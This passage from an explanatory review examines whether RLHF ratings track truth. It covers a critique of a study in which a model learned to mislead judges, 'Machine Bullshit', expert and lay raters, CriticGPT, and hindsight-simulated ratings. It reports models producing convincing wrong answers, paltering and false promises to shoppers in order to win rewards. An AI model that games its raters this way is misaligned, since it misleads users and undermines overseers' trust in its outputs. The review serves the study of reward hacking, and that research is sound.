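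The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether the argument was true, so it could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. The general reward model, trained on ordinary conversations, also had to score arguments without the passage.

The model being trained also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 88.6 per cent of those in the training set and 86.4 per cent of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it chose the right answer more than nine times in ten when it had the full passage.

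Under these conditions the model usually had to guess, and it could only learn to argue more persuasively. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Chandna and colleagues think this makes the experiment closer to a deliberate attempt to produce misleading answers than to the standard RLHF that Wen and colleagues said they were studying.

To test the objection, they reran the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, along with the reward.

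A further run kept the newer model and instructions but went back to the missing and shortened passages.

| Set-up | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, shortened passages | Rose | Fell slightly, to about 50% |
| Newer model and instructions, full passages | Rose | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Newer model and instructions, shortened passages | No longer rose while accuracy fell | Stayed close to chance |

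The difference between the last two rows shows how much the full passage helped the model learn to answer correctly. But the original pattern disappeared even without the full passage, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. Chandna and colleagues didn't test those two changes separately. Either way, the original pattern depended on details that a developer would probably change.

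The rerun covered only one of the three settings, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so they do not know whether people would accept more or fewer wrong answers from the improved model. Its higher accuracy means it gives fewer wrong answers, but those could still be unusually convincing.

### Whether the missing information was a flaw

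In a reply that Chandna and colleagues included with their critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. The missing passage was meant to simulate the position of real people, who cannot check every answer against a long article in a few minutes. Earlier studies of how people can supervise AI systems had also withheld the passage from human judges. The researchers added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for deception. They also said that many companies still shorten texts during training because they lack computing power.

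Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never explained this choice, and that judges in one of the earlier studies had help, such as a tool that checked quotations. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the inputs for the model being trained, even though that model received part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have recognised that withholding the passage from the reward model was part of the design.

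The reply reasonably describes an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the rater has no access to the facts. It is less convincing as a simulation of hurried people, because the readers in the human study had the passage in front of them and, before training, judged correctly 57 to 59 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned from such judgements with access to the passage would have had some information about correctness, though not much.

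The amount of information in the reward makes a large practical difference. Suppose the model is right half the time and the false positive rate rises from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as it did with the general reward. Wrong answers that raters accept then rise from about 23 to 35 per cent of all answers. If accuracy instead rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with the same rise in the false positive rate, that share would fall from about 24 to 20 per cent. Users would see fewer errors that raters had accepted, although each remaining error would be harder to notice.

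### What the human study still shows

The critique concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model and does not invalidate the human verdicts. People with access to the passage and a financial reason to be right accepted many more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing. A model that learned to satisfy an automatic reward could therefore also mislead people. This was not inevitable, since earlier work reviewed by Wen and colleagues had often found that training against flawed automatic rewards produced text that people could easily recognise as bad.

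The reading experiments do not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt the study measures how strong the incentive is when developers train on annotators' ratings, and think the reported effects are probably much too large.

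The programming result has held up better, although the same critics also found problems with it. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result still depends on ten raters and on a reward based on two easy tests. A developer could improve that reward by adding harder tests.

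*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before training. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test set called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. This supports the idea that satisfaction can rise during training while honesty falls, but the result concerns the model's language and does not repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison of verdicts with known answers.

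A more decisive replication would give a current model the full passage, train it on judgments from people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, and ask new raters to judge its answers under the same time limit. It would also need to report both accuracy and false positives, since training could improve one and worsen the other.

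## Experts, assisted raters and ratings given after the outcome

Even raters with good reason to be careful, like Wen and colleagues' readers, can accept many wrong answers. A developer who wants more valid ratings can hire people who know the subject, help raters check answers, or collect ratings after the answers have had consequences.

### Medical answers judged by lay people and physicians

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay people judge medical advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The researchers called an answer highly accurate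 if it scored at least 10 out of 12, and put the other 44 per cent in a low-accuracy group. This group could include answers that no physician had judged inaccurate, such as one with one "yes" and three "maybes".

In the first experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected from guessing, and their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

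| Judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is limited evidence about how well people judge accuracy, because the doctors' answers had not been selected for accuracy and people found them harder to understand. For training, the gap between the two groups of AI answers matters more. Lay people favoured the more accurate group on every question in the table, but only slightly. The difference in trust is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a random trust rating from the high-accuracy group would be higher than one from the low-accuracy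 group about 56% of the time.

The participants were imagining someone else's medical problem, and GPT-3 is much less capable than current assistants, so the study cannot show how often patients now receive bad advice. It shows only that lay ratings predicted the physicians' verdicts poorly.

The four physicians who set the standard for accuracy knew that they were judging an AI system, which may have lowered their ratings. Six other physicians, who did not know which answers came from doctors and which from GPT-3, found no clear difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three of the original physicians, who did know, rated the AI answers lower on all three. They may have been stricter in general, but that would have affected doctors' and AI answers alike, so knowing the source probably influenced their ratings. Blind raters might have kept some answers out of the low-accuracy group,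 which would have made the test of lay people fairer.

A developer can easily hide the source of a response from experts, but experts also disagree with one another, as the graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes sometimes did.

### Teachers' preferences as training data

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected expert preferences during marking for a large university probability course. For each student's work, the marker saw two AI-written comments and could choose one, edit one or write a new one. An edited or new comment counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, directly on about 1,400 of these comparisons and used the new version for the next assignment.

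Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared the model's comments with GPT-4o's, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained model 56.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 40.2 per cent, and considered neither comment suitable in the remaining 3 per cent. During real marking, however, staff wrote their own comments for 49 to 71 per cent of the students' answers, excluding one assignment with technical faults.

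The test relied on the same kind of judgement as the training, so it shows that the model had learned what the staff liked, which was the researchers' aim. If the staff have the authority to decide how to address students on their course, their preference is the right criterion. But if a developer wants comments that help students learn, staff preference is another proxy, and Woodrow and colleagues did not measure learning.

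An automated check gives some reason to distinguish experienced teachers' preferences from teaching quality. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored comments from 0 to 1 on several qualities. The trained model's comments scored higher than GPT-4o's on correctness (0.93 against 0.86) and positive tone (0.99 against 0.91), but lower on suggesting improvements (0.16 against 0.23). The teachers' own comments scored 0.32 on suggesting improvements. Staff who preferred the trained model had nevertheless praised its practical suggestions. The automated judge may have missed some of these, and a student whose answer is already right may need none. Still, a model that encourages students more but suggests fewer improvements could please experienced teachers without teaching better.

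### Getting more from scarce experts

The main resource expert ratings use is the experts' time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to use less of it on tasks that an expert can judge but a computer cannot check. They trained a model against a reward model, paused to collect an expert's written assessments of the model's latest answers, used these to update the reward model, and then resumed training. The pauses were meant to limit over-optimisation.

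One small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments in AI safety. Ye and Benton measured success as

share of gain recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score after full expert training − starting score)

Full expert training, in which the expert scored every answer, raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans.

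| Reward model | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| Updated through a rubric in its instructions | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert ratings | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on the expert's written assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For the plans, rubrics did no better than an unchanged reward model, but retraining worked well on both tasks. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores deteriorated sooner than those trained on the full assessments, so it may be worth paying experts to give reasons.

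The rubric method saves a lot of expert time but can still need a lot. It used about 3,000 expert ratings for the stories, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Training entirely on expert ratings would take about 25,000 hours.

In both tasks, though, the "expert" was a stronger AI model, a version of Claude Opus, standing in for a person. A human expert would get tired and might write less useful assessments. Ye and Benton measured success by the same expert's scores, so a method that recovered 100 per cent of the gain would also reproduce the expert's mistakes. Experts make fewer errors from ignorance than lay people, but they can share professional tastes and prejudices, and they may judge in haste, as Hou and colleagues warned about citations.

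### AI critiques for people who review code

A developer can also keep the same raters and show them possible mistakes to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's problems. They tested it mainly on short programs written by ChatGPT.

The OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them, so that they could check whether a critique mentioned a known bug. To make the bugs hard to find, they also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. A second set of programs contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which were more natural but easier to find, since an earlier rater had already caught them.

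The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know a software library the code used, and some bugs were hard to find.

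Other contractors compared critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes without knowing who had written them.

| Comparison | First critique preferred | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and an unaided reviewer | 62.8% | 58 to 67% |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT and an unaided reviewer | 60.4% | 56 to 65% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57 to 69% |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure appears to be the preference in the second row, which would make it a human rating too. The contractors who compared the critiques had a description of the known bug, so their ratings were better informed than most.

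CriticGPT's critiques also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial faults than people's did. Reviewers who started from its comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than those written by reviewers without it.

The researchers could adjust this balance. They generated 28 versions of each critique and kept the one with the highest value of

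reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data, because they never trained an assistant on the assisted ratings.

They did apply the critic to real training data for ChatGPT, mostly on tasks other than programming. When the critic reported a problem in an answer that a first annotator had rated "flawless", they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, people found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the people who received them saw only answers the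 critic had flagged. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have lowered some ratings.

In the experiment closest to ordinary preference rating, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The critic was an early version and wrote only one critique of each solution, so a better critic might have helped. But reviewers found these problems hard, and hard problems are where they most need assistance.

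### False alarms and reliance on faulty help

Each false alarm takes time to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code base and run programs. They want it to make only comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

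Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if the chance that it is right is above about 21 per cent. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 43 per cent. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that often wastes their time. When a reviewer instead supplies a reward for training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

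Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. That is better evidence of the comments' quality than a favourable rating, although people can change code that was already correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping raters. Raters who saw an AI model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model had got wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence, or arguments for opposite verdicts, did not. A developer can therefore reduce raters' reliance on the model by showing them evidence or opposing arguments instead of a single verdict.

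*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which a model had low confidence, where a developer would most want a human opinion. In one form of help, people saw the model's suggestions. They adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions. If each question received equally many judgements, about 43 per cent of the adopted suggestions were right, compared with 38 per cent of all suggestions, so people filtered out few of the bad ones. This help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, accuracy was not detectably different from that of unaided people.

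Giving raters the same help creates another difficulty when a developer averages their ratings. Suppose unaided raters are right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. With a critic's help, they are right 85 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, where the critic misleads them.

| Correct verdicts | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
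|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| With the critic | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The critic helps a single rater but makes a large panel worse, because everyone receives the same misleading advice. Real unaided raters share mistakes too, so the difference would be smaller in practice. McAleese and colleagues also note that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. Using different critics for different raters would help only if those critics made different mistakes.

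### Ratings after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes asking for ratings after the rater has seen the outcome of the conversation. For example, someone who asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when the conversation ends, then discover at home that the set has only 4K.

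An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, much as the ratings in Lang and colleagues' work depended on raters' beliefs about events they could not see. A chatbot's answer can raise those expectations, so training may reward false promises. In the new method, a second model, called a world model, predicts what happens after the customer's decision, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the chatbot. The prediction does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a false promise no longer improves it.

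In the shopping task, a customer with one requirement chose among three products. The chatbot had a list of their features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. Liang and colleagues defined the benefit to the customer as

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did

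Someone who paid $1,000 when a suitable set cost $800 would therefore score 0.8. A large language model served as the customer, the rater and the world model during training. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but the benefit rose only when ratings were given after the simulated outcome, and it fell below zero with immediate ratings.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 per chatbot, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

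| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction ratings did not detectably differ between the two chatbots, although one left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. For that chatbot, immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with how much customers benefited. The two chatbots' ratings diverged only once customers knew what they had bought. Graduates' ratings of their courses had hardly changed with time alone, but these customers learned explicitly how their choice had turned out.

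The difference between the chatbots is large but less certain than the statistics suggest, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance. People in the same scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question saw the same reply, so the result depends more on the ten scenarios than on 200 separate conversations. No one spent real money. A language model had supplied the ratings used in training, so the study tested how the chatbots affected people, but not how people's later ratings would affect training.

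Information about the outcome can also be incomplete. A buyer who learns that a television meets their requirement may be satisfied without knowing that another suitable set cost half as much. People who bought nothing received no new information, even if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also trained a version that gave the simulated customer full information about the options, which real customers rarely get.

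The method's main weakness is that the outcome shown to the rater is only a prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort a prediction it cannot influence, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cheap brand will last for years, the rater will see simulated customers who are happy with it, and training will favour recommending that brand. The results of medical or career advice are also much harder to predict than whether a television has a listed feature.

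Real outcomes would avoid this error, but they arrive slowly, and developers cannot ethically expose people to bad advice just to collect ratings. Software is one of the easier cases, since a developer can see within weeks whether accepted code needed fixing. Someone who changes career on an assistant's advice may wait years for a result, which by then will depend on many things besides the advice.
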